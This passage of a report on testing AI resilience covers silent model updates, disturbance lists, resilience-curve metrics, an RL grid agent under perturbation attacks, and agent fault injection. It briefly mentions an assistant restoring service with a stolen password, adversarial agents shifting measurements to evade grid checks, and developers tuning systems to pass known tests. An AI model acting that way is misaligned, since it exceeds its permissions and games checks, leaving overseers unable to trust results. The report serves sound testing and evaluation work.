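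The result suggests that a team can follow the method from planning to measurement. It is weak evidence that FAIREST produces better designs than other methods, because many sensible responses would beat a degraded model that does not change its behavior. A stronger comparison would test the same agents in clear conditions, to show how much performance the strategy restored, and test a simple rule such as slowing down when visibility drops. It would also count how many agents got across, because an agent can avoid mines by not moving.

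The demonstration covered an environmental disturbance. SERC leaves simulated cyberattacks and passing thresholds to future work. A team that adopts FAIREST today would get help deciding what to test, but would have to set its own thresholds.

### A silent model update, written as a test

ISO/IEC's 2024 outline for its reliability project describes an application that uses a commercial language model over the internet. The supplier always provides the latest version. Newer versions have generally improved the application's results, but some have stopped producing output in the format the application needs, so the developers have had to rewrite their prompts. The outline treats this as a reliability issue because testers can estimate how often an update breaks the application. A resilience test would start with an update that does break it and measure what happens next.

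Changes in output format caused about eight of the 150 incidents that Paul and Nandy collected. Such failures may affect many organisations on the same day, because most companies rent their models from a few suppliers. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that apparently diverse systems can depend on the same underlying model. A backup from another company is little help if it runs on the model that changed.

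Suppose the scheduling assistant's model writes each booking as a line of data, with the month before the day, and a program copies the line into the calendar. After an update, the model puts the day first. The program visibly rejects 25 March because there is no month 25, but it reads 4 March as 3 April and silently books the wrong date. Over a 365-day year, it would reject 221 dates (about 61%), misread 132 (about 36%) and get 12 right because the day and month numbers match, as in 5 May.

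Brtis and colleagues say a resilience requirement should include the capability and its target value, the disturbance, the stress it puts on the system and the timeframe. A test based on such a requirement could look like this for an office that makes 60 requests an hour.

| Part of the test | Setting |
|---|---|
| Required capability | Answer every request, confirm no wrong dates, and book correctly again within four hours |
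| Point of entry | Between the model and the program that reads its output |
| Severity | Day and month swapped in one output in ten, or in every output |
| Duration | From the start of the run until it stops |
| Repetitions | 100 runs at each severity |
| Quantity observed | Wrong dates confirmed, time to the first alarm, time until correct booking resumes |
| Stopping rule | Ten swapped outputs in a row lead to correct bookings, or eight hours pass |

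The tester can't order the supplier to update its model, so a small program swaps the day and month in the model's output. It also records the original date, so the tester can tell whether each wrong booking came from the swap or from the model's ordinary mistakes. The test runs on copies of the calendars so that it doesn't affect real meetings.

The swap lasts for the whole run because a supplier's update doesn't go away by itself. If the tester reversed the swap after half an hour, the assistant would appear to recover without any repair.

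The test is repeated 100 times at each severity because language models can respond differently to the same request. If the assistant passes all 100 runs at one severity, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about 3% of such runs. With 20 passes in 20 runs, that limit would be about 14%. Paul and Nandy also used 100 trials for each of the 23 faults they injected, with and without each protection. The tester has to set the number of runs in advance, or they could stop as soon as the results look good.

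This test could show that a protection that works elsewhere fails in this office. Paul and Nandy tested a circuit breaker, a program that cuts off a failing component and returns a prepared answer instead. Theirs activates after five failures in 30 seconds. At 60 requests an hour, the office would see only one failure a minute even if every output were unreadable. The breaker would never activate unless each failure triggered several rapid retries. The misread dates wouldn't count as failures unless the breaker checked the content of the output, as Paul and Nandy recommend.

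Repeating the test is harder when people take part, because an engineer who has found the swapped dates once will look for them the next time and repair the problem in a few minutes. The office could repeat the automatic part of the test 100 times and hold a few unannounced drills for the staff, each with a different change in format.

After a real update, an engineer might tell the model to put the month first again, and the model would probably comply, but the extra program would keep swapping the dates. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which repairs would work against a real update and switch the program off when somebody makes one of them. If the supplier still offers both versions of the model, switching between them would be more realistic, but other behaviour may change along with the date format.

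The test does not cover avoidance. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* recommends canary releasing, which means giving a new model to a small group of users before everyone else. An office that could choose when to update might catch the swapped dates by trying the update on three volunteers first. It cannot run this trial if the supplier changes the model without warning, so it has good reason to ask for a fixed version in the contract.

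### Why no list of disturbances is complete

Passing the date test shows that an assistant can handle swapped dates. It is weaker evidence that the assistant can handle other format changes, and weaker still that it can handle a failed calendar or a hidden instruction. The tester can add those disturbances to the list, but no list will cover every disturbance.

If every system faces the same published list, buyers can compare the results, but developers can also prepare for it. A developer who knew about the date test could add code that detects swapped days and months. The assistant would then pass every run but still fail when an update wrote "half past two" instead of "14:30".

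This can happen without any intention to cheat. Paul and Nandy drew their 23 injected faults from the same list of failures that their protections address. They found that strict checks on the data passing between components prevented 92% of integration failures. This result is good evidence that the checks work against known kinds of mismatch, but weaker evidence that they would work against new ones. Paul and Nandy caution that all their figures come from one system with six components and are not guaranteed to hold for others.

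The alternative is to let each team choose disturbances that suit its own system. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on robustness standards under the EU's AI Act, argues that the relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the model. It proposes an exhaustive taxonomy for each domain. No taxonomy will be exhaustive, but a shared one for scheduling assistants would at least let buyers compare them. If each supplier chose its own list, a product that passed 90% of its tests might be worse than one that passed 70%.

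Testers could keep the list of disturbances hidden and publish only the general kinds it includes. This makes it harder for developers to prepare for particular items, but the list won't stay hidden for long. If an assistant books 3 April instead of 4 March, for example, its developer can work out the disturbance from the assistant's logs. Testers can delay this by running the system on their own machines and releasing only overall results, but that also makes it harder for the developer to fix the fault or dispute an unfair test.

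Developers are less likely to learn randomised disturbances in advance, because the tester can publish the whole range and draw new ones for each test. A program might randomly choose each disturbance's point of entry, severity, starting time and duration. Developers could still prepare for the whole range, but if it is wide, that preparation would be useful. Random draws also let the tester estimate how often an assistant would fail on disturbances that weren't tested. An assistant that passes 100 random draws without a failure would probably fail on fewer than about 3% of the disturbances that the program generates.

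The 3% applies only within the chosen range and depends on how often the program picks each kind of disturbance. If one draw in a thousand would bring the assistant down, 100 draws have about a 90% chance of missing that failure. One system may also get easier draws than another by chance, which the tester can avoid by giving both the same draws on the same day.

Lists of disturbances also go out of date as the world changes, and renewing them regularly addresses this. New incidents are a natural source of new disturbances, but they will include few silent failures, which people often don't notice. Renewal makes scores difficult to compare across years. If the average score drops from 80% to 70%, the systems may have got worse or the list may have got harder. Keeping some disturbances from the previous edition and running one unchanged system on both editions would help distinguish between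 these explanations.

Randomisation seems the most useful of these for accidental disturbances because its results apply beyond the exact cases tested. It works best with a small published set of disturbances that developers can use to fix their systems, and with a new range every year or so.

Attackers are harder to plan for because they choose the disturbance that works. Brtis and colleagues suggest that an assessor who can report only one number should report how likely the required capability is to be available, weighting each scenario by its probability. The office can estimate the probability of a calendar outage from past records, but it can't do this for hidden instructions in meeting titles, because an attacker may put them in attachments once the office blocks them in titles. How often each attack occurs depends on the defences, so last year's figure may be useless after a repair.

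Standard and Beling partly solve this by advising testers to "observe the System rather than the Adversary". There are countless ways to make the assistant book a wrong date, but the tester can inject the wrong date directly and measure how long it takes anyone to notice and correct it. The result applies to many attacks, including some that nobody has invented yet, but it underestimates that time for an attack that also disables the alarm.

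For hostile disturbances, it therefore makes sense to omit probabilities and report what an attacker achieved with a stated amount of effort. Brtis and colleagues include "cost to the opponent" among their candidate metrics. A result might be that two skilled testers with 40 hours and no inside knowledge got the assistant to confirm a false meeting, and the office took three hours to discover it. Another office could repeat the exercise with the same limits, although its testers might be better at it.

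## Measuring the loss and the recovery

A test run produces a log of the system's performance before, during and after the disturbance. A plot of this performance over time usually shows a dip, and most measures of resilience describe the dip's size and shape. Michel Bruneau and colleagues introduced this curve in earthquake engineering in 2003. *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021) reviews 273 publications that use or discuss such curves for power, water, transport and other infrastructure.

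### Drawing the curve

The tester first chooses a measure of performance at time t, P(t), such as the share of tasks the system completes correctly. The tester then sets the baseline P₀, the performance the system would have shown without the disturbance. In a short test, this can be the average over the hour before the disturbance. The tester then introduces the disturbance and records the fall in performance, its lowest point and the recovery, until performance settles or the observation period ends.

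In the original version of the curve, performance drops at once and climbs back in a roughly straight line, so the gap between the curve and the baseline forms a triangle. Many real curves are less regular, because performance can keep falling as one failure causes others, stay low until somebody starts a repair, or stop improving before it has fully recovered.

Poulin and Kane sort performance measures into three kinds: availability (how much of the system works), productivity (how much service it provides) and quality (how good that service is). Each kind gives a different picture of the scheduling assistant's outage, which had ten minutes of half-wrong bookings and twenty minutes of provisional times. The table assumes one request a minute.

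| Performance measure | Normal | 10:00 to 10:10 | 10:10 to 10:30 | Loss over the half hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability: share of requests answered | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 requests |
| Productivity: share of requests correctly booked | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 23.5 requests |
| Quality: share of requests without a wrong booking | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.5 requests |

During the outage, the productivity curve is lowest after the assistant switches to provisional times, but the quality curve is highest then because the assistant confirms no bookings and so makes no wrong ones. If the office required the assistant never to confirm a clash during an outage, the quality curve is the relevant one.

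None of these curves includes the two clashing meetings that remain after the outage ends. A separate count of uncorrected clashes would show when that damage is gone.

Eisenberg, Alderson and Seager criticise the whole approach in *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?* (2019). They drew several curves for the 2017 near-collapse of the Oroville dam and found that the measured resilience depended on the timescale and on whether they treated the dam's function as storing or releasing water. They conclude that the curve is the wrong model because it hides the adaptive actions that saved the dam.

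The curve still seems useful for a planned test with a stated requirement, but their objection partly applies there too. An assistant that restores its service with a stolen password can have the same curve as one that waits for the calendar to come back, so the tester also needs the log of actions.

### What to calculate from it

Six quantities cover most of what people calculate from a performance curve.

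- **Depth of loss** is the baseline minus the lowest value of P(t).
- **Time to recover** runs from the start of the fall until performance is back at the baseline. Some authors start the clock at the lowest point instead, which gives a shorter time.
- **Degree of recovery** is the share of the fall that the system has regained by the end: (P_end − P_min) / (P₀ − P_min), where P_min is the lowest value and P_end the final one.
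- **Time below the floor** is the total time that P(t) spends under the lowest acceptable performance.
- **Resilience loss**, L, is the area between the baseline and the curve over an observation window of length T:

 L = ∫₀ᵀ [P₀ − P(t)] dt

- **Share retained** is the part of the normal performance that the system delivered over the same window:

 1 − L / (P₀T)

Suppose two AI systems each complete 90% of their tasks, so P₀ is 0.90, and the floor is 0.70. After a disturbance, system A's completion rate drops immediately to 0.40, then rises linearly back to 0.90 over two hours. System B's rate drops to 0.80 and stays there.

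A's loss is a triangle 0.50 high and two hours long, so L is ½ × 0.50 × 2 = 0.5. B's loss is a rectangle whose area grows by 0.1 every hour. A climbs by 0.25 an hour, so it takes 1.2 hours to rise the 0.30 from 0.40 to the floor.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Time to recover | 2 hours | Never recovers |
| Degree of recovery | 100% | 0% |
| Time below the floor | 1.2 hours | 0 hours |
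| L over 4 hours | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Share retained over 4 hours | 86.1% | 88.9% |
| L over 10 hours | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share retained over 10 hours | 94.4% | 88.9% |

L has an awkward unit, performance multiplied by time, but it is easy to interpret if tasks arrive at a steady rate. At 60 tasks an hour, A's loss of 0.5 means 30 more failed tasks than usual. B fails six more tasks than usual every hour, so its total matches A's after five hours.

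L weights every hour equally, so it can mislead when tasks don't arrive at a steady rate. If only two tasks arrived each hour at night, the same two-hour dip would cause A to fail only about one additional task. The tester can weight each hour by the number of tasks that arrive in it, or count the additional failures instead.

B's degree of recovery also depends on the formula. Poulin and Kane found that some authors divide the final performance by the original performance instead of calculating how much of the lost performance the system regained. That formula gives B a recovery of 89%, although B has regained none of the performance it lost.

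The share retained compares a system only with its own baseline. A system that completes half its tasks with or without a disturbance retains 100%, while B retains 88.9% even though it completes many more tasks. Comparing systems therefore requires the baseline as well as the share.

### How long to keep watching

B retains 88.9% over any window because its performance stays the same amount below normal. A's share rises with the length of the window because its loss stops growing after two hours. Over a week, A retains 99.7%. As Poulin and Kane note, the share approaches 100% for any system that recovers fully as the window lengthens. A supplier could therefore make a serious outage look trivial by reporting an annual figure.

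Their review found four common ways to set the end of the window: the expected recovery time, the longest recovery time, a limit that matters to the people affected (such as how long a region's water reserves last), and a period of years spanning many disturbances. For a single test of an AI system, a limit that matters to users seems best. An office might use one working day because staff can sort out the bookings overnight. If no limit is obvious, the tester can plot the share against the length of the window. For A and B, the lines would cross at five hours.

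Some definitions end the window when the system recovers. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) calculates the share retained this way. By this method, A retains 72.2% over its two hours. But a system that fell just as far and took two weeks to recover in a straight line would also retain 72.2%, because the loss and the window grow in proportion. B would have no score, because its window never ends. A fixed window avoids both problems.

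The start of the window can also be uncertain, especially when performance declines gradually. Strzoda and colleagues trained four machine-learning models to label the stages of a disruption, using data from simulated wireless networks, where performance drops suddenly. They then applied the models to 270 simulated disruptions at an airport, where queues build up slowly in bad weather. The models tended to detect the start of the decline late.

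This delay caused an average error of about 10% to 15% in the share retained, depending on the model, but only about 2% to 6% in L. Performance is still close to normal at the start of a slow decline, so leaving that part out removes very little loss but lowers the average performance over the rest. L is therefore the safer number to report for gradual disturbances. All the simulations had a single disruption followed by a full recovery, so real systems may produce larger errors in both measures.

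### A baseline that moves

The baseline during a disturbance is how the system would have performed without it, so nobody can observe it directly. A before-and-after comparison assumes that performance would have stayed the same. That is reasonable for an hour-long laboratory test, but in real use the scheduling assistant may do worse every Monday morning, even without a disturbance, because people ask for more complicated meetings then.

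Poulin and Kane distinguish three kinds of baseline. The first is fixed at a single value. The second varies with time, such as the usual demand for electricity at each hour, but does not respond to the disturbance. The third changes in response to the disturbance. For example, an evacuation reduces demand for water, so a damaged water network may seem to perform better. Similarly, an AI assistant's success rate can rise without any repair if staff stop sending it difficult requests during an outage.

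*Causal resilience curves* (Zhang, Hörcher and colleagues, 2023) examines how much the baseline matters on the Hong Kong metro. It uses detailed records of passengers' journeys to study how three disruptions affected travel speed, crowding and demand. Comparing a disrupted day with an average of normal days would not isolate the effect of the disruption, because metro failures are more common at busy times and in bad weather, both of which also affect passengers directly.

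The method, called synthetic control, takes a weighted average of days without disruptions, with the weights chosen so that the average closely matches the disrupted day up to the moment of failure. The same weighted average then estimates how the rest of the day would have gone without the failure.

Zhang and colleagues tested the baselines on the hours before the first disruption, when the correct values were known. For journey time, the mean squared error was 0.50 with the weighted average and 1.63 with the plain average. Some curves based on the plain average or on a regression model showed demand and comfort rising as soon as the disruption began, which contradicts how the metro operates.

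They also ran placebo tests, in which they picked a day without a disruption, pretended one had happened, and calculated its effect on travel speed. A sound method should find little effect. The measured effects of two of the three real disruptions were distinguishable from the placebo results. The effect of the third, a 12-minute interruption at a transfer station where passengers had more alternative routes, was not.

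A placebo test is easy to run on an AI system. The tester runs the whole procedure without any disturbance and measures the loss. If that loss is 0.1, a loss of 0.15 in the real test is weak evidence that the disturbance had an effect.

Software testers, unlike metro operators, can also run an undisturbed copy of the system at the same time, on the same requests, and use its performance as the baseline. Any change in the requests then affects both copies. Zhang's approach remains useful for failures in live service, when no second copy was running. It needs at least about a month of records, and it works poorly when one disruption begins before the effects of the last are over.

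### A test on a simulated power grid

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) uses undisturbed runs as the baseline for an AI agent that manages congestion on a power grid. Managing congestion means keeping the flow of electricity within what the lines can carry, for example by changing how they are connected. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

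The tests ran in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator, on a small standard network with 14 connection points. The results are averages over 35 runs, each lasting up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks of simulated time.

Tjhay and colleagues disturbed the agent with three programs, called perturbation agents, which each changed the measurements it received in a different way. They did not change the simulated grid.

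- The **random agent** imitates faulty sensors. At each step it starts a new error with a set probability, from 20% to 100%. It sets one measurement to zero or multiplies it by a random factor, and the error lasts half an hour on average.
- The **gradient agent** imitates a subtle cyberattack. At every step it tries tiny changes to each measurement to find out which ones make the best action less attractive to the AI. It then shifts the measurements in that direction, by no more than 10% so that the grid's own checks don't detect it.
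- The **learned agent** trains by reinforcement learning to choose when and how to attack. It can do nothing, replace up to three measurements with zero or a very large number, or make small changes that push the AI towards a particular action.

Tjhay and colleagues measured robustness and resilience separately. The robustness measures include the total reward, the number of steps before the grid fails, the reward per action and how often the disturbance changes the AI's decision. The resilience measures include the area between the disturbed and undisturbed reward curves, the time from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward, and the time from that low to the highest reward that follows. They also compared the states of the disturbed and undisturbed grids to see whether the AI could undo the effects of its mistakes.

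The AI scored well on the robustness measures against the random and gradient agents, keeping more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time in most settings. But under the random agent it took many more actions to earn the same reward, and such actions can cost money. The learned agent cut total reward, survival time and reward per action each to below 30% of normal.

The resilience results are harder to interpret. The last two columns of this table give the average number of steps from the lowest point to the highest point after it.

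| Disturbance | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Area between reward curves per 1,000 steps | Return time, reward | Return time, grid state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 6.1 | 47.4 | 527 | 331 |
| Random, 40% | 14.8 | 145.9 | 481 | 339 |
| Random, 60% | 19.3 | 55.1 | 411 | 321 |
| Random, 80% | 26.6 | 111.4 | 393 | 288 |
| Random, 100% | 33.7 | 78.0 | 405 | 304 |
| Gradient | 1.7 | 9.8 | 467 | 452 |
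| Learned | 53.4 | 109.3 | 518 | 1,057 |

The learned agent did far more damage than the others, yet its area is smaller than that of random errors at 40% or 80%. It also caused the fewest dips in reward, at 0.38 per 1,000 steps. This is probably because a grid failure ends the run, so the curve stops just when the loss should be greatest. If the tester gave every step after a blackout a reward of zero, the learned agent would probably have the largest area by a wide margin. Any test in which the system can fail completely needs a rule for scoring the steps after the failure.

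The state of the grid is a clearer warning sign. The grid took 1,057 steps, or more than three and a half days, to return to its closest match with the undisturbed grid after the learned agent's attacks, compared with 24 to 28 hours after random errors.

A deeper loss doesn't always take longer to recover from. In one run with the learned agent, the grid's state changed sharply and was back to normal about 20 steps later. A smaller change in the same run took about 200 steps to reverse. This is a good reason to report depth and recovery time separately.

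### Noise and repeated runs

As random errors on the power grid became more frequent, the AI changed more of its decisions, as one would expect. But the area between the reward curves rose, fell, rose and fell again, and was almost twice as large at an error frequency of 40% as at 100%. With 35 runs and no confidence intervals, it is impossible to tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

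The two return times would also suggest degradation and recovery even in an undisturbed system. They measure the time from the lowest reward to the highest one after it, and any fluctuating curve has such points.

Simple success rates also vary by chance. Suppose an undisturbed system completes 90% of its tasks and gets one task a minute, and the tester calculates its success rate every ten minutes for four hours. There is an 83% chance that at least one of those 24 rates will be 70% or lower, and about a 27% chance that at least one will be below 70%. A tester who used the lowest rate to measure the depth of loss would report a large loss even though nothing had disturbed the system.

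L is less sensitive to this because lucky and unlucky stretches tend to cancel out, but one run is still too few to compare similar systems. Over four hours at one task a minute, A loses an average of 30 tasks to the disturbance and B loses 24, but each system's loss typically varies by about six tasks from run to run. If the tester ran each system once, A would look at least as good as B about a quarter of the time. With 100 runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly four to eight tasks, which clearly favours B.

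The tester can estimate such intervals by bootstrapping: drawing many random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the estimate varies. The tester should draw whole runs instead of single tasks, because all the tasks in one run depend on the same outage and the same recovery attempt. This makes 240 tasks from one run much weaker evidence than 240 tasks from separate runs.

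Poulin and Kane warn against averaging the curves from all the runs and measuring the result, since the average curve may not resemble any actual run. Suppose a system has a backup that works in two runs out of three. Performance stays at 0.90 in those runs and falls to 0.40 for an hour in the third. The average curve never drops below 0.73, so it passes a floor of 0.70, although one run fell far below that floor. The tester should instead calculate each measure for each run and then report the average and the spread. The two methods give the same average only for L.

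Noise also makes it hard to tell when a system has recovered, because performance may briefly reach the baseline by chance and then fall again. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this by requiring a group of AI agents to return to the best available action within a maximum time and then keep it up for a minimum time. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calculates the degree of recovery from the average error over a period before the attack and another after the recovery, so a brief chance improvement has little effect.

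A tolerance also helps, because small fluctuations around 0.90 then no longer matter. If the office counts 95% of the baseline as recovered, A recovers after 1.8 hours. B still doesn't recover, because 0.80 is only 89% of the baseline.

Runs that never recover need to be reported separately. If 80 of 100 runs recover in an average of 20 minutes and the rest never do, the 20-minute average describes only those 80. Leaving out the other 20 makes a system look faster if it fails completely in its hardest runs than if it recovers slowly from them. A clearer report would say that 80% of runs recovered within the window, in 20 minutes on average.

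*Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) points out that a system's response is always specific to the event, so repeating a test gives a more precise result only for the disturbance tested.

### RESMETRIC and the choice of measures

*RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) presents a free program that calculates about a dozen measures from any record of performance over time. Some need only the performance curve, such as the area under it, the time it spends below a threshold and how often it drops below one. Others describe individual dips, including their lowest point, their length and how much of the lost performance the system regains. The program can also multiply several of these measures together.

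Koenig and colleagues point out that a short, deep dip and a long, shallow one can have the same area. For example, A and B have both averaged 0.80 at five hours. B has a higher lowest point and spends less time below the floor, but A recovers more fully.

The measures that describe dips depend on where each dip starts and ends. RESMETRIC can detect dips automatically in three ways. The first treats everything between two peaks as a dip, the second uses a threshold, and the third finds steady stretches and treats the gaps between them as dips. The third works best on noisy data but takes minutes, while the others take less than a second.

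In a demonstration, Koenig and colleagues compared four programs that identify gases in a pipeline from sensor readings. The sensors get worse with age, so their readings drift slowly. One program learned once and never updated, and its accuracy was always below the 80% threshold. The other three stayed above it until near the end.

They then calculated antifragility, the degree to which a system's resilience improves from one disturbance to the next. The program that never updated scored highest, although it was the least accurate. When they switched from the peak method to the one based on steady stretches, its score almost doubled and two of the others dropped to zero. The fourth had no score because only one dip was detected in its curve, so there was no second dip to compare.

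This result shows that measuring improvement without the level of performance can mislead. It also shows that the method of finding dips can affect the result as much as the system does. A tester who caused the disturbances can enter the dips by hand. Otherwise, it seems wise to try at least two methods and to distrust any ranking that changes between them.

Poulin and Kane found in their review no agreement on which measure is best. For a test of an AI system, a reasonable minimum to report would be the baseline, the depth of loss, the time below the floor, L over a fixed window, the share of runs that recovered, and the curves themselves. The curves take up little space, and readers with different needs can calculate other measures from them.

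### Systems that end somewhere new

Some systems don't return to their original state. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes elasticity, in which a system returns to its earlier state, from plasticity, in which it reorganises itself to keep working under new conditions. The curve may also overshoot. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) reports that a heating system's curve can rebound before it settles at a new normal level. A tester who stopped measuring when the curve first returned to the baseline would miss that final level.

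L can be misleading when a system ends up performing better than it did before the disruption. Suppose system C behaves like A for two hours, but its engineers then install an improved model that completes 95% of its tasks. C is now above its old baseline, so L falls by 0.05 an hour. After 12 hours, L is zero and the share retained is 100%. After that, L is negative, and C scores better than a system that was never disturbed.

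Koenig and colleagues got negative losses from an existing combined measure, so they added one to the average loss to keep it positive. The calculation then works, but the later gain still cancels the earlier harm. Reporting the harm and the gain separately is clearer. At 60 tasks an hour, C failed 30 more tasks than usual during the first two hours and then completed three more than usual every hour. The people whose tasks failed may not be the ones who benefit later.

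The improvement may also be unrelated to the disturbance. If the engineers had already planned to install the new model that afternoon, C would have reached 95% without the outage. Comparing C with an undisturbed copy that receives the same planned updates would reveal this, because both would improve. If the engineers built the new model because of what they learned from the outage, the gain is real, and 0.95 becomes the baseline for the next test.

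## Agents that must recover during a task, and the people who rely on them

A power grid supplies electricity every second, so a tester can measure its performance at any moment and plot it over time. A software agent works through a task in steps and often produces no result to measure until the last one. Suppose the scheduling assistant has to arrange a call between five offices. It looks up each office's time zone, finds a free hour, and sends the invitations. If it gets one time zone wrong at the start, every later step can still succeed, and a plot of successful tool calls would then stay at 100% even though the call is set for the wrong hour.

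Clock time is a poor measure of an agent's recovery. The same correction might take two seconds or two minutes, depending on how busy the language model's servers are. Counting steps avoids this problem, but it gives a harmless lookup the same weight as an email to 500 people.

"Recovered" can mean several things. Suppose an assistant sends meeting invitations with the wrong time zone. If someone spots the error, the assistant can complete the task by sending correct invitations, but it hasn't undone the damage until it also cancels the old ones. Or it might notice the error itself, find no hour that suits everyone, and tell the organiser. That is much better than leaving the wrong invitations in place, but both outcomes score zero if only completed tasks are counted.

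### A baseline for each stage of a household task

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) addresses this problem for simulated robots that do household tasks. It compares each step with undisturbed runs at the same stage of the same kind of task. The stage depends on how far the task has progressed, what remains, and the robot's current mode of operation. The undisturbed runs provide a stage baseline, which consists of the usual time, effort, progress and risk per step, and the usual amount of work remaining.

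The framework uses this baseline to measure rebound, stability and graceful extensibility.

Rebound is about the extra work a robot needs to return to acceptable execution. The formula for this recovery cost is, in simplified notation:

 C = (1 / W) × Σ (actual step time / usual step time) × g

W is the work that would normally have remained when the disturbance began. The sum runs from the step where the robot departs from normal execution to the step where it returns. The intensity g combines excess planning and perception, excess physical effort, and lost progress and added risk. Effort below the baseline counts as zero, so a step that takes less effort than normal can't offset one that takes more.

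Suppose a robot drops a cup when it has 10 units of normal work left. It needs four steps to get back on track, each taking twice the usual time at an intensity of 3, so its recovery effort relative to the remaining work is 4 × 2 × 3 / 10 = 2.4. If it had only 2 units left, the same four steps would give a value of 12. Testers should therefore disturb every system at the same stages of the task.

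Stability is about how much a small change, such as a reworded instruction, upsets the robot's progress. A separate program estimates at each step how well the task is likely to turn out, and an instability score ℓ rises when these estimates jump around. The measure is the largest change in that score relative to the size of the disturbance:

 β = max |ℓ(disturbed run) − ℓ(original run)| / size of disturbance

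A lower β is better. Because β is a maximum, it can rise but never fall as testers try more disturbances, so comparing two systems is fair only if both faced the same disturbances.

Graceful extensibility is about how well performance holds up as the severity λ rises from 0 to 1. At each level, the framework calculates five ratios, for progress, completion, recovery cost, instability and safety violations. Each ratio is at least 1 if the system is within its limit. The margin M and the stress capacity λ* are then:

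 M(λ) = (average of the K smallest ratios) − 1

 λ* = the largest λ at which M(λ) ≥ 0

Averaging the K smallest ratios can hide a failure. If K is 2 and those ratios are 0.8 for safety and 1.2 for progress, the margin is zero and the system passes, although its safety violations are a quarter above the limit. The framework's separate check on single runs would catch this because it uses only the smallest ratio. Another weakness is that a system could fail at a severity of 0.4 but pass at 0.8, and still get a capacity of 0.8.

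The experiments covered 400 household tasks and ten systems, most of them published methods for controlling robots with AI models. The disturbances changed physical conditions, the state of objects and the wording of instructions. In successful runs by six of the systems, physical disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3.

| System | Recovery cost | β | Stress capacity | Success rate |
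|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 | 38.5% |
| CoPAL | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 | 55.8% |
| AgentEvolver | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 | 48.8% |
| CycleVLA | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 | 22.2% |
| InnerMono | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 | 49.5% |
| Reflexion | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 | 56.3% |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded about equally often, but Reflexion used almost five times as many resources to recover. This difference is the best argument for the framework, because success rates alone would not show it.

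The other measures also need to be read alongside the success rate. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost but failed most of its tasks. The formula for recovery cost requires a step at which acceptable execution resumes, so it gives no value for a robot that never recovers. A system that fails in all the hard cases could therefore have a low recovery cost. CycleVLA had a higher stress capacity than Reflexion but less than half its success rate.

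The researchers then tried to improve one system in three ways. To reduce recovery cost, they gave the planner hints about likely faults, such as an object that had moved. Recovery cost fell from 59.1 to 33.7, but the completion score also fell, from 0.887 to 0.819. To improve stability, they added a record of finished and unfinished subtasks. This barely changed β (0.679 to 0.677), while the completion score fell from 0.903 to 0.750. To improve graceful extensibility, they added a monitor that detects repeated waiting and prompts for a useful action or a stop. The completion score rose from 0.833 to 0.917, but recovery cost rose from 36.7 to 99.6.

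The unmodified system's recovery cost ranged from 36.7 to 59.1 across the three comparisons, and the results have no error margins, so the small changes may be due to chance. The large changes suggest that a designer who improves one measure should check the others.

### Counting the tasks in which an agent recovers

Estimating a stage baseline takes many undisturbed runs. Simpler measures count tasks or steps, and *Defining AI Agents* collects several of them. One is multi-step task resilience, which AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*. It covers recovery from errors that include misread instructions, failed steps, tool errors and context lost during a long task. A recovery counts only if the agent also finishes the task successfully.

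Because the measure divides recoveries by all multi-step tasks, it can rank the worse agent higher. Suppose two agents each do 40 tasks. The careful one makes errors in 10 tasks and recovers in 9, so it scores 22.5% and finishes 39 tasks. The careless one makes errors in 30 tasks and recovers in 15, so it scores 37.5% and finishes 25.

Dividing by the number of tasks with an error gives 90% and 50%, which ranks the agents correctly. This measure can still mislead, because a careful agent may make errors only on the hardest tasks, where recovery is also hardest. The tester can avoid this problem by giving every agent the same fault.

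AlShikh and colleagues report scores of 23% to 29% for four agent designs, but no agent did any of the tasks. They generated the outcomes from probability distributions they had chosen for each design, so the scores illustrate the formula but are not evidence about real agents.

The other two resilience measures have little to do with recovery. The chain robustness score is the success rate on tasks with at least three steps, and can be measured without any disturbance. The adaptability delta is how much an agent improves after seeing a few examples. An agent that goes from 60% to 85% scores 25 points, while one that starts at 90% can score at most 10.

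*Defining AI Agents* also includes a loop rate, the share of an agent's actions that repeat earlier ones. A high rate can mean that an agent is stuck, but sensible retries after a timeout also raise it. The compendium's fault robustness ratio, taken from Rabanser and colleagues, is accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Like the share retained on a performance curve, it has to be reported with the baseline.

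### Breaking an agent's tools on purpose

Fault injection exposes every agent to the same faults. *When Tools Fail* uses 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Its faults are either visible, such as an error message, or silent, meaning a well-formed but wrong answer, and each is either temporary or permanent. The recovery rate counts only runs in which the agent encountered the fault. If a tool fails permanently and no alternative exists, stopping gracefully counts as success.

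The table shows the percentage of tasks that three models completed. In the rows marked "hint", the prompt warned the model about possible failures.

| Model | No fault | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, hint | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
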